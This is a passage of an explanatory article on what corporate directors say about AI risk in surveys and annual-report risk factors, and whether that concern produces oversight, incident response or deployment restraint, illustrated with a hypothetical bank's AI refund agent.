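# What corporate boards believe about AI risk and whether it affects safeguards

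## How a board's view of AI risk could lead to safeguards

Investors and regulators now expect the boards of companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) to oversee its risks. These range from a chatbot misinforming customers to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Directors say in surveys that AI worries them, and many companies list it as a risk in their annual reports. It is much harder to establish whether this worry changes what companies do.

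Here, "board belief" means what directors think AI could do to their company or to others, how likely they think that is, and who they think is responsible for dealing with it. Nobody outside the boardroom can observe these beliefs directly. A safeguard is a measure that lowers AI risk in practice. Several steps lie between a board's belief and a safeguard. Most of them are private, and a company can stall at any of them.

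### What a board does and what it leaves to managers

Shareholders elect directors to oversee a company's management, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Say-on-pay Vote* glossary page. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, set out the board's main functions in its 2023 principles of corporate governance. The board chooses the chief executive and replaces them if necessary. It guides strategy, reviews annual budgets and oversees major spending and acquisitions. It also decides how much risk the company will accept and reviews the policies managers use to stay within that limit.

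Directors have a legal duty of oversight, but it does not require them to carry out risk management themselves, which is the managers' job. In a memo published by Lawdragon (2024), the law firm Wachtell Lipton advised that directors cannot and should not take part in day-to-day risk management, but should actively monitor it.

Committees of a few directors each do much of the monitoring. An audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, and other committees handle pay and director nominations. Banks usually have a risk committee too, because financial regulators commonly require one. Committees monitor and advise, but under the OECD principles the whole board remains responsible for the decisions unless the law provides otherwise.

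AI does not fit neatly into this division of labour. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for directors from the accounting and consulting firm, spreads the subject across nearly every committee. It assigns AI in financial reporting to the audit committee, AI's effects on the workforce to the compensation committee, and directors' own AI education to the nominating and governance committee. A technology committee could take the lead, but only 17% of boards in the S&P 500 index of large American companies have one, up from 15% in 2021.

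Most of what directors know about their company's AI comes from the managers they oversee. Jørgensen and Heide (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, describe part-time directors who meet periodically and rely heavily on what management presents. They expect AI tools to narrow the information gap by giving directors analysis that only managers used to have. That may happen, but a tool that summarises board papers is still limited to what managers chose to include. The OECD suggests the older remedy of letting outside directors speak directly to the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and hire independent advisers at the company's expense.

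### From a director's worry to a change in practice

A hypothetical bank's customer-service department wants to approve refunds with an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. When a customer disputes a fee, the agent would read the complaint, check the account, decide whether to refund the fee, and issue any refund. It could pay fraudsters who have learned which wording gets a refund, reject valid claims, or repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

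A director's worry can lead to a change in that agent only if the board puts the subject on its agenda, a committee takes responsibility for it, and managers report on it. Someone then needs the money and authority to change how the agent works, and has to make the change.

A director who reads about a retailer whose AI agent gave money away might conclude that the bank's AI agent could do the same. That belief is specific enough to act on, unlike a general sense that AI is risky. A director who thinks refunds are the technology department's problem will not raise them. Many directors doubt that their boards know enough about AI. In PwC's 2026 survey, 71% named it as the board capability most in need of strengthening.

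The rest of the board may not share one director's worry. The board has a few hours of meeting time to cover the refund agent along with interest rates, capital requirements and perhaps a merger, and the agent may reach the agenda only as a line in a cost-saving programme. Advice to boards can encourage that framing. Of the six actions that PwC recommends, two mention risk in their titles, and one of those is about "the risks and controls that let AI scale".

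If the board does discuss the agent, the discussion most naturally belongs in the risk committee. But the audit committee may already handle the governance of AI models, and each committee can assume that the other is asking about refunds. A committee's existence also doesn't prove that directors care about its subject. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, complained that when disclosure rules make companies either adopt a governance practice or explain why they haven't, some form a committee just to avoid explaining. He was talking about nominating and compensation committees, but a board under pressure from investors could add AI to a committee's charter for the same reason.

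The committee then needs reports. PwC recommends closer review for AI systems that use sensitive data, interact with people outside the company, act autonomously, are important to the business or are subject to regulation. The refund agent meets all of these criteria. PwC's sample measures for boards include the share of high-risk systems that pass testing and the number of significant incidents that staff escalate to senior leadership. The second number depends heavily on the threshold for escalation, so a zero could mean that nothing went wrong or that staff considered a few hundred bad refunds too minor to report.

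Reporting to boards looks like a weak point. Only 18% of directors in PwC's survey said they receive good or excellent information linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance. The figure was 25% for information on AI investments and returns, and 31% for workforce readiness. These are directors' own ratings, so they could reflect rising expectations as well as poor reports. But a board that distrusts the information it receives will struggle to use it to challenge managers.

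A board can also influence safeguards through money and authority. A single refund agent is too small to appear in the annual budget that the board reviews, but directors can fund the people who test such systems. They can also make sure that somebody, probably the chief risk officer, has the power to stop a launch that the head of customer service wants. However, many AI costs rise with use, as PwC points out, so an agent could spread through the bank without any one purchase large enough to need the board's approval. And if executives earn bonuses for cutting the cost of each complaint, they have a financial reason to resist the risk committee's requests for caution.

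As a final step, the bank might cap the agent at $50 per refund, send larger or doubtful cases to an employee, and check a sample of decisions every week. These safeguards can still fail. An employee who approves two hundred recommendations in a shift may stop reading them, or the cap may be written in a policy document but not enforced by the software. A supplier may also switch on a similar agent inside a product the bank already uses. For that reason, PwC wants a company's inventory of AI to cover tools inside third-party software and tools that employees use, as well as systems the company built.

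### When influence runs the other way

A decision that management has more or less made can also shape the board's beliefs, because directors form their views from papers that managers write. A head of customer service who believes in the AI agent can persuade the board to believe in it too, and a chief risk officer who wants a bigger budget can make the board worried.

An incident can abruptly change a board's view of AI risk. If a fraud ring drains $2 million through a bank's AI refund agent over a weekend, the directors will hear about it on Monday and soon form views on AI agents. Good monitoring has a similar effect, because a bank that looks for bad refunds finds more of them and its directors hear more bad news. In that case, the safeguard leads to the concern. A regulator could also cause both by sending a letter that demands controls and alarms the board.

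If a statistical study found that companies with worried boards have strong safeguards, it would not show whether the worry led to the safeguards or the reverse. A belief that precedes a safeguard is better evidence of the board's influence than one that appears alongside it. A record of directors asking for something that managers had not already proposed would also help.

### What counts as a safeguard

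Three kinds of outcome count as safeguards here. Oversight means the committees, reports, metrics, audits, staff and budget a board uses to check how management handles AI. Incident response means detecting an AI failure, reporting it upward, containing it and changing practice afterwards. Deployment restraint means delaying, limiting or cancelling the use or release of an AI system because of its risks.

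Even a sincere statement of concern is none of these. The table pairs a sentence the bank might publish with something that someone with access to its records could check.

| Outcome | Statement of concern | Observable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | "Our board takes AI risk seriously." | The risk committee receives refund error rates each quarter and has paid for an independent test of the agent. |
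| Incident response | "AI errors could harm our reputation." | Staff noticed duplicate payments, switched the agent off within an hour, told the committee and fixed the fault before restarting. |
| Deployment restraint | "We are committed to responsible AI." | The bank postponed the launch by three months because the agent failed a fraud test. |

Oversight is the easiest of the three to see from outside and the furthest removed from the agent. A committee can receive reports for years without changing a single refund, so evidence of oversight shows that a company has built part of the chain, but not that the rest works. Restraint is hard to identify because it depends on motive. Companies often postpone software because it is late or too expensive, and a delay counts as restraint only if risk was the reason.

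### Where outsiders can look

Board meetings are private, so researchers depend mostly on director surveys, proxy statements, governance guidance and the risk factors in annual reports.

Surveys provide the most direct evidence of what directors believe about AI risk. Consultancies, law firms and directors' associations run them and publish the totals for other directors and for clients. Directors usually answer anonymously, and no disclosure rule applies. A director therefore risks nothing by ticking "very concerned", and outsiders cannot match an anonymous answer to what that director's company did. Sponsors may also have something to sell. PwC, for example, surveys directors every year and sells AI assurance services.

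Most listed American companies must file an annual report for investors, called Form 10-K, with the SEC. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report, and the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy. The law still forbids materially false or misleading statements, where "material" means important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know.

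The 10-K has a section for risk factors, which describe what could materially harm the company or its investors. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements, governs this section. According to FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must discuss the material factors that make investing in it speculative or risky, and concisely explain how each affects the company. The rule discourages generic risks and requires companies to put any they include at the end. If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

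Item 105 does not require a company to describe its controls, and according to the SEC guide, risk factors in practice concentrate on the risks rather than on how the company addresses them. The bank's risk factors may therefore not show whether it has a safeguard against rogue refund agents, even if they discuss that risk at length.

Risk factors are also a poor record of anyone's private worries. Atkins, who as a commissioner supported extending them to annual reports in 2005, recalled expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". They have since become one of the longest parts of the average 10-K, and he now calls them "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". This is partly because a published warning can help a company defend itself if shareholders later sue. Even the version he hoped for would have recorded management's fears, which the board may not share.

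Fewer companies may soon disclose risk factors in their periodic reports, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed lighter reporting requirements for most listed companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposed the proposal in its current form, wrote that it would let about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis omit risk factors from these reports.

The proxy statement has more to do with the board itself. Companies send it to shareholders before a meeting, usually a month or two after the 10-K appears. FINRA's *Prepping for Proxy Season* explains that shareholders at the annual meeting elect directors, approve the auditor and vote on matters such as executive pay and shareholders' own proposals. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* describes how companies can put some of the information required in the 10-K into the proxy statement and refer readers there, provided they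 file the proxy statement within 120 days of the end of the financial year.

Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K is the important rule for AI oversight. It requires a company to disclose the extent of the board's role in risk oversight, such as how the board administers that function (eCFR, *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*). Another paragraph of Item 407 requires the company to disclose who sits on its audit, nominating and compensation committees, how often they met and, briefly, what they do. A company can comply without revealing what any committee discussed.

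The SEC has enforced Item 407(h) to some extent. *Staff Comments* (2023), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, cited a law firm's count of three dozen letters over the previous year in which SEC staff asked companies to expand these disclosures. Among other things, the staff asked whether and why a board would keep direct responsibility for particular material risks. The SEC is considering cuts here too. In September 2026, it proposed to end the federal rule that makes companies publish shareholders' proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. That would remove one of the few parts of a proxy statement that management does not initiate.

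Unlike the other kinds of evidence, guidance describes what boards should do. Law firms, accounting firms, investors and international bodies write it for directors, and it isn't binding unless a regulator or stock exchange adopts it. The Wachtell Lipton memo, the OECD principles and most of the PwC guide are guidance. They are good evidence of what a well-advised board has heard, but only weakly indicate what it believes.

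An outsider who read all four kinds of source about the invented bank might learn that directors generally worry about AI, that advisers want boards to track high-risk systems, that this bank lists AI errors among its risks, and that its risk committee oversees technology. They would learn about the $50 cap on refunds only if the bank chose to mention it.

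## What directors say worries them about AI

About 600 directors of US public companies took PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, published in September 2026. PwC asked them which AI-related risks "most concern you from a board oversight perspective" and let them choose up to three from a list. Of the 561 who answered that question, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44% chose significant investment without clear returns, and 35% chose overreliance on AI outputs leading to weaker human judgment.

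PwC highlights only these three answers, and their shares add up to 148%. Directors could each choose up to three answers, so the shares of all answers could total as much as 300%. Up to about half of the choices may have gone to other worries.

PwC also asked which skills the board needs to strengthen to oversee the company better, again allowing up to three choices. AI was chosen by 71%, more than twice the share for the next answer, according to PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), a web summary of the survey. In the summary, PwC calls AI "the leading skill" these directors want to strengthen and cybersecurity their "leading" AI concern, and it uses similar wording in its guide for boards. The questions can't support that wording, because directors who chose three answers didn't indicate which one mattered most.

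### Other surveys of directors

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, polls directors every quarter. Between 16 and 30 June, 132 public company directors answered a question about "the top business issues on your board's agenda in the upcoming quarter", choosing up to five (Sikora, 2026, *NACD Quarterly Survey*). The most common answer was AI, which 65% chose, followed by shifting economic conditions (52%), cybersecurity threats (43%) and geopolitical volatility (38%).

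In the first quarter of 2025, only 27% had chosen AI. Even in a random sample of 132 directors, chance could move a figure like 65% by about eight percentage points either way, but the rise since then is far larger. NACD (2026) also surveyed 76 directors of private companies in the same two weeks, and 74% of them chose AI. The gap between private and public companies could easily be due to chance.

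Directors who want AI on the board's agenda aren't necessarily worried about it. Some want their companies to use it more. One private company director told NACD that using AI well had not been a priority and that "the board is pushing management to do so". Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* presented NACD's list of agenda items as a list of concerns.

Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) shows how much directors' stated worries depend on the question asked. In autumn 2025, the trade publication and the Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells software to boards, surveyed more than 200 directors of US public companies. Many of the questions touched on AI or technology.

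| Question | Answer related to AI or technology | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance areas that will demand the most board attention (up to two) | AI and technology-related regulation | 50% |
| Most pressing topics for the next board meeting (up to three) | AI and other digital or technology risks and opportunities | 44% |
| Issues that are hardest to oversee (up to three) | Technological developments, including AI | 40% |
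| Top company priorities for 2026 (up to three) | Deploying AI across the business | 38% |
| Greatest opportunity in 2026 | Technological disruption | 25% |
| Biggest risks to the organisation (up to three) | Technology that disrupts the business model | 19% |
| Greatest risk in 2026 | Technological disruption | 7% |
| Biggest risks to the organisation (up to three) | Leak of confidential information through unsanctioned AI use | 5% |

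The same directors, surveyed in the same weeks, gave answers that could be quoted to show either that AI preoccupies them (the top of this table) or that they are complacent about it (the bottom). The survey is also more than a year old, and the NACD figures suggest that AI has taken up more of boards' attention since then.

WTW, an insurance broker and advisory firm, worked with the law firm Reed Smith to survey directors, officers and risk managers around the world for its *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report* (2026). AI-related risks were among their top concerns, according to a press release from Willis, WTW's broking business (*Geopolitical and AI related risks among top concerns for directors and officers*).

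A subject can get high ratings in this survey without ranking as a top risk. Diversity, equity and inclusion was very or extremely important to 52% of respondents, yet Willis said it had dropped off the global risk agenda. The survey also included risk managers, whose job may lead them to rate risks highly.

The accounting firm BDO also surveys directors, and *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that boards expect keeping pace with AI and emerging technologies to be their most significant challenge. For the previous edition, a market research firm surveyed more than 200 public company directors in August and September 2025 (BDO, 2025).

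The answers suggest that directors see AI in at least five ways: as a cyber and data problem, an investment that may not pay off, a race, a threat to human judgment or a legal liability. This grouping is inferred, because none of the surveys asked directors how they picture AI. One director could easily hold several of these views. Each view points towards different safeguards, and the invented bank from the previous section, with its AI agent that approves refunds, helps to show how.

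### AI as a cyber and data problem

The most popular answer in PwC's survey combines several problems: criminals using AI to attack a company, the company's own AI leaking customer data, and employees pasting trade secrets into a chatbot. Grouping them probably raised the answer's share, and makes it hard to know which ones worried the 69% who chose it.

Directors' comments to NACD are mostly about attackers. One wrote that AI was making ever-present cyber threats worse, and another said their company had already experienced deepfake voicemails. A third mentioned Claude Mythos, a model announced by the AI developer Anthropic in April 2026 that can find security flaws in software. Sikora considers Mythos a clear reason why AI and cybersecurity are newly prominent on board agendas.

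The timing partly supports that. Economic conditions still ranked first in a survey of 108 public company directors that closed on 1 April (NACD, 2026). But AI had already tied with the economy for first in December 2025, months before the Mythos announcement, so the announcement can explain only part of the rise.

A board with this view already knows to ask for tighter control over who and what can access the company's systems, faster repair of security flaws, checks on suppliers and a rehearsed plan for a breach. Some of these measures would make the refund agent safer whether the problem was a thief or a software fault. For example, restricting it to the refund system and to payouts of $50 or less would limit the damage from either. Incident response gains the most of the three kinds of safeguard, because companies have practised it for cyberattacks. In Corporate Board Member's survey,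 63% of directors said their crisis planning covers cyber events, and 27% said it covers AI-related risks.

However, security teams mainly look for intruders, and the agent is a system the bank has authorised. If it wrongly rejects valid claims, nobody has broken in and no data has leaked, so a security team may never examine it.

A board that mainly fears criminals who use AI can address that fear without changing how its own company uses AI. It might buy more AI to defend itself. The 69% is therefore weak evidence that directors want limits on their own companies' AI systems.

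### AI as an investment that may not pay

The second most common worry in PwC's highlights is wasted money. Hodge (2026), reporting on the PwC survey in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, wrote that companies could waste their AI spending because directors don't understand how the technology works or creates value.

Directors have some reason to worry about returns from AI. In PwC's survey of chief executives, 56% said AI had neither raised their companies' revenue nor lowered their costs. PwC advises boards to centralise decisions about AI spending, measure results and decide where the company should "lead, lag, or exit". The *Global Board Governance Survey* (2026) from Protiviti, a consulting firm, recommends that boards discuss AI at every meeting as it begins to deliver the returns their companies expect. Most boards don't do this.

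Financial discipline can improve oversight. If every AI project needs a budget, an owner and a measurable result, the board can at least find out which projects exist. Companies will also cancel some dangerous projects because they lose money. But that isn't deployment restraint, because the objection is to the losses rather than the risk, and it would no longer apply if the same project became profitable.

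A board that asks only whether AI is paying for itself could end up cutting its safeguards, as the refund agent shows. If the agent wrongly rejects one in ten valid claims, the bank keeps that money, so the agent may look better in a report on returns than one that pays every valid claim. The fraud test, the weekly sample of decisions and the employee who reviews doubtful cases all count as costs, so cutting them would make the return look higher.

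### AI as a race the company could lose

BDO's finding about "keeping pace" could mean that directors struggle to follow the technology or that they fear competitors will use it better. PwC's 2025 survey is similarly ambiguous. More than two in five directors named keeping up with the pace of change as a top AI concern, according to CIO Dive.

Corporate Board Member's survey gives clearer evidence for the competitive view. In it, 25% of directors called technological disruption the greatest opportunity of 2026, while 7% called it the greatest risk. Corporate Board Member wondered whether directors were underestimating how quickly competitors built around AI could overturn established businesses. That risk would come from other companies' success with AI, so the natural response is to adopt AI faster.

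Advisers encourage directors to worry about falling behind on AI. PwC tells boards to ask whether management is moving "bold enough and fast enough". It also reports that S&P 500 companies which put more than 0.5% of revenue into AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21% between 2022 and 2025, while those investing less fell 2% short. The comparison leaves out companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft that supply the technology. It doesn't show that AI spending caused the difference, since companies already doing well have more money to spend on AI, but it may well make directors feel that their own companies are behind.

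A competitive board would probably favour AI training, directors with technical backgrounds and frequent reports on adoption. Directors who understand AI agents can ask managers better questions about them, so these measures could strengthen oversight, depending on what directors choose to ask. They won't learn about wrongly rejected refunds from reports that only count how many employees use AI.

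Fear of falling behind competitors weakens deployment restraint more than it weakens other safeguards. If a bank's AI refund agent fails its fraud test, the bank could postpone the launch by three months, but a director focused on competition would worry that another bank will get ahead in that time. One private company director described the problem to NACD (2026) as balancing the "Fear of Missing Out" with the "Fear of Messing Up".

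Corporate Board Member's figures from late 2025 suggest that directors worried more about falling behind on AI than about its risks. When asked for up to three company priorities, 38% chose deploying AI across the business, while 12% chose strengthening cybersecurity and data privacy. Only 6% chose strengthening the company's whole risk management programme, and 6% chose oversight of suppliers and other third parties. The figures show where directors want new effort, not what they consider unimportant, because directors may have left out areas they think already work well.

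### AI as a threat to human judgment

In PwC's survey, 35% of directors chose overreliance, the worry that people will stop thinking for themselves. In commentary for *What Directors Think*, the recruitment firm Korn Ferry described a related concern that managers will hand decisions to AI and then be unable to explain who made them or why. *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz, 2026) lists errors by AI among the reasons that AI risks are rising on board agendas.

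This view comes closest to concern about misalignment, because directors who hold it accept that an AI system can produce bad results without an attacker, a leak or a failed investment. It also leads directly to a safeguard, keeping a person in charge of important decisions. PwC recommends that management define where human judgment is "non-negotiable" and specify when someone must approve, review or override what an AI system does.

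Some boards have started with their own decisions, and 49% of directors are reviewing which of these should remain human-led, according to Jørgensen and Heide. That is sensible, but a board makes few decisions, usually slowly and with several people in the room, while the refund agent makes thousands.

Human approval is not much of a safeguard at that volume. The bank bought the agent so that employees would not have to read every complaint, and for most refunds nobody reads the agent's output before it acts, so there is no human judgment to weaken. Making those decisions safer requires limits on the system itself, such as the cap on payments, tests before launch and a way to switch it off. A board that sees the problem as inattentive employees might pay for training and neglect these limits.

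### AI as a legal liability

Half of the directors in Corporate Board Member's survey expected AI and technology regulation to be among the compliance areas needing the most board attention in 2026, and 41% said it was the compliance area boards most underestimate. Those figures look large partly because both questions were limited to compliance. When the same directors could choose any topics for their next meeting, only 5% chose regulatory compliance.

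WTW's survey covers the risks to directors themselves. Directors' and officers' insurance helps pay when someone sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. Ruiz warned that many boards lack the skills and insurance readiness for AI, which leaves them more exposed to regulators and lawsuits. That may be right, but WTW arranges this insurance, so one would expect it to give this warning.

A board worried about liability would want written policies, legal review, careful disclosure and records of what its AI systems decide. If a bank discovers that its AI agent has been rejecting valid claims, it can use records of every decision to find the affected customers and pay them. Without those records, it could still fix the agent, but it couldn't easily compensate the customers.

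Insurance moves the cost of a failure to someone else and makes the failure less likely only if the insurer insists on better controls. Directors who worry about liability also focus on the risk of being sued, which can be a poor guide to harm. A customer who loses a $30 fee dispute is unlikely to hire a lawyer. Thousands of such disputes might lead to a class action or draw in a regulator, but only if somebody notices the pattern. A board that thinks mainly about liability also has little reason to look for types of harm the law doesn't yet cover.

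### What the surveys cannot detect

None of these five views includes much fear that an AI system might pursue the wrong goal, or that AI could cause a catastrophe beyond the company. Directors may not have these fears, but the surveys would not easily detect them if they did.

Corporate Board Member offered 18 specific answers to its question about the biggest risks to the organisation. Only one mentioned AI, and it described an employee leaking information by using a tool without permission. A director afraid of an AI agent acting against its instructions would have had to choose "Other" (8% did) or an unforeseen "black swan event" (31% did), but directors could also have chosen either answer for reasons unrelated to AI. NACD offered only one option for AI, so its results don't distinguish directors worried about human extinction from those worried about the price of software licences.

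The comments that NACD published are the closest these surveys come to letting directors speak freely. Besides cyberattacks, the directors wrote about workforce planning, capital allocation and the pace of innovation. One came closest to describing a catastrophe, writing that AI, cyber threats and geopolitical tensions together raise "systemic risk across critical infrastructure". None described an AI system working against its users. This suggests that misalignment isn't prominent in directors' minds, but the evidence is weak because NACD was asking about next quarter's agenda and chose which comments to print.

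In PwC's survey, 35% of directors chose overreliance, but others may also worry about it because they could choose only three concerns. A director with six worries had to leave out three, while a director with one mild worry could tick a single box and have it count just as much. The results show which worries directors chose most often, but they are a poor measure of how strong those worries are and don't measure how likely directors think each outcome is.

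Neither NACD nor Corporate Board Member reports a response rate with its survey results. Directors who complete a governance survey are probably more interested in governance than most, so the results could overstate how much attention the average board gives to AI.

Sponsors can also shape the message, and Diligent provides the clearest example. In the *What Directors Think* survey, 10% of directors said their boards had incorporated AI tools into scenario planning over the past five years. Diligent announced the results under the title *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools*. Yet in the same survey, 56% said their boards used AI at least minimally in overseeing risk and strategy. The web page for Diligent's *What Directors Think* (2026) also advertises an "AI Board Member" that will let directors enter every meeting "knowing nothing was missed".

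Diligent and other sponsors probably influence the findings through the questions they ask and the answers they promote. There is no reason to think any of them invented numbers. A firm that sells training, software, audits or insurance has an interest in finding that directors feel unprepared. It has less reason to ask whether directors would accept lower profits to avoid harming people outside the company.

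The same problem exists outside the United States. In an international survey by Board Intelligence, reported in Associations Now, 86% of directors said rigid or inconsistent processes had recently led to delayed, rushed or poor decisions. The report recommended more tools to streamline the information boards receive, and Board Intelligence sells software for preparing board papers.

### Concern without much knowledge

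Many directors say their boards lack expertise in AI. In Corporate Board Member's survey, only 8% said their board had strong AI expertise, while 35% reported a significant gap. For cybersecurity, 21% reported strong expertise and 16% a significant gap. Technological developments, including AI, were among the hardest subjects to oversee for 40% of directors, compared with 17% for cybersecurity.

This may help explain why cybersecurity leads PwC's list. Boards have dealt with it for years and know what a breach looks like. A director who finds AI confusing could reasonably focus on the part that resembles a familiar problem. But directors may also be right that cyberattacks and data leaks are the most serious AI risks most companies face now. We can't tell from the surveys whether directors made a considered judgment or gave a familiar answer, because the surveys included no questions about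 how the harm would happen.

Self-assessments are suspect too, though here they may be too generous. In May 2026, PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of executives conducted with The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 95% of executives who sat on their company's board rated it good or excellent, compared with 26% of those who attended only some board meetings. PwC suggests that executives who see more of a board better appreciate the trade-offs it faces. Board members may also rate themselves generously. If directors generally do, their low ratings of their own AI expertise are more credible, and the real gap could be larger than they report.

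## What the risk factors in annual reports show

A risk factor in a Form 10-K is published under the company's name, unlike an anonymous survey answer, so outsiders can compare the warning with what the company later did. But it is weak evidence of what a board believes, partly because directors don't write it.

### How a risk factor gets written

A company's lawyers usually start from last year's text. They ask managers what has changed, read what competitors have published, and circulate a draft to outside lawyers, the auditor and the audit committee. At least a majority of the directors must then sign the 10-K. A signature shows that a director had the chance to object to the passage on AI. It doesn't show that the director asked for the passage, or noticed it among the 13 pages of risks in the average Fortune 500 filing, a figure cited by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025),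 in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*

Some lawyers think the risks that companies choose to highlight are revealing, even if the new AI warnings can look like a legal precaution (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2025, *What Corporate America Fears About AI*). But Lee also describes the drafting as "inherently defensive" and often influenced by comparison with peers.

Copying between companies can increase the number of AI warnings without much board discussion. Once several banks warn about AI, a bank that doesn't will look careless if something goes wrong, and its lawyers can easily find suitable wording. One sample in *The Most Common AI "Risk Factor" Categories*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, is general enough for almost any company to use. It warns that new AI rules "may impose additional compliance burdens or expose us to liability".

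### What the law encourages companies to write

US law gives companies a reason to warn investors about things that could make a forecast wrong. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast that proved wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings. Suppose the invented bank tells investors that its refund agent will save $40 million next year. A risk factor about fraud and errors by AI agents would help the bank defend itself if the savings fell short and investors sued. The protection would be the same whether the bank's directors were very worried about the agent or had never discussed it.

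Because the warnings must be meaningful, lawyers have some reason to name a particular risk, but less reason to describe controls. If the bank tells investors about its $50 cap and the software ignores the cap, investors could sue over what the bank told them.

A warning can also create legal liability if it describes an event as possible when it has already happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases about data misuse and breaches. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million in 2018 after the SEC charged it with failing to disclose a large data breach. Facebook agreed to pay $100 million in 2019 for misleading investors by presenting the misuse of user data as a possibility when it had already occurred. Facebook's investors also sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let part of their case proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review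 that decision but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without ruling on it.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. If fraudsters have already taken $2 million from the bank through its AI refund agent, a statement that AI agents "could" be exploited might mislead investors. The bank's lawyers could add that this has happened, or leave the sentence alone on the grounds that $2 million isn't material to a large bank.

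A company sometimes faces less legal risk by saying nothing about a problem than by describing only part of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over silence alone under a key part of the SEC's main antifraud rule, though they can still sue over statements that mislead because of what the company left out.

Companies can also get into trouble for AI-washing, which means exaggerating their use of AI. The SEC has repeatedly warned against it, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recount, and in 2025 the agency charged Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over misleading statements about its AI product. Large companies seem to have faced little risk so far. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), written by consultants at the Brattle Group, counts 23 AI-related cases that the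 SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Most involved promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place. Only three involved public companies, all small. The count excludes administrative proceedings, such as the one against Presto.

AI-washing cases mainly discourage companies from boasting about AI. They may also encourage companies to add warnings to their annual reports, because lawyers who can't get a marketing claim about AI removed can still disclose that the technology might not work.

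### The rise in AI warnings

The most quoted figures come from The Conference Board, which counts the S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a material risk. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 (CFO Brew, *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks*, 2025). It reached 72% in 10-Ks available by 15 August 2025 (The Conference Board, *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*) and 83% by December 2025 (The Conference Board, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026).

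A company files only one 10-K a year, and most S&P 500 companies file theirs by March. The rise from 72% to 83% within 2025 is therefore probably due more to late filers, or to changes in how companies were counted, than to boards becoming more worried over the autumn. According to CFO Brew, the Conference Board also counts robotics and automation as AI, which may partly explain why the number of industrial companies disclosing AI risks rose from 8 to 48 in two years.

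In the August 2025 data, The Conference Board found that 38% of companies cited risks to their reputation. Of these, 45 companies cited the fallout from disappointing AI projects, and 42 cited errors or inappropriate responses by AI that deals with customers. The refund agent would fall into the second group. Cybersecurity was the second most cited risk at 20%, the same as in 2024. Among legal risks, 41 companies cited changing regulation and 24 cited intellectual property.

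Cybersecurity would probably come first among AI risk factors if they reflected what leaders worry about most. It ranked first in PwC's survey of directors, and in The Conference Board's survey of 130 executives for its 2026 report, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches as one of the most significant AI-related risks for their company. Drafting conventions may explain some of the difference between surveys and annual reports, because companies already have a risk factor about cyberattacks and their lawyers may see no need to add one about cyberattacks that use AI.

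Smaller companies show a similar rise. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers checked 385 keyword matches by hand, and only two were unrelated to AI. However, the count includes even passing mentions. The average company had 2.7 different sentences about AI in its risk section in 2024.

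In the same year, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the section describing their business, while 7% mentioned it only in the business section. A company can face risks from AI it doesn't use, such as a competitor's product or a criminal's deepfake. But the same pattern would also appear if lawyers were adding AI to the list of things every company warns about.

The studies also disagree about which risk companies mention most. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found mostly legal and competitive risks in the filings they sampled, while The Conference Board ranked reputation first. One warning about a biased chatbot could count as a legal, reputational or technical risk, so these rankings depend heavily on how researchers sort the text.

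### Warnings without controls

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed American technology firms. They found that many of the sentences were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing to reduce the risk. They judged this by reading and didn't measure how common the problem was. Item 105 doesn't require such detail, so some of these companies may have had controls they didn't describe.

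Some companies said more. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies admitted that it could not fully validate how AI systems turn inputs into outputs. Cognizant, an IT services company, warned that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias requires significant investment, which could affect its profit margins. In that passage, Cognizant did not say whether it would delay a product that failed the tests.

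The large technology companies tended to blame outsiders for AI risks, such as people who misuse their models, and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems. They largely omitted the most severe risks. MIT FutureTech has examined this gap in 200 companies.

### How specific are the warnings?

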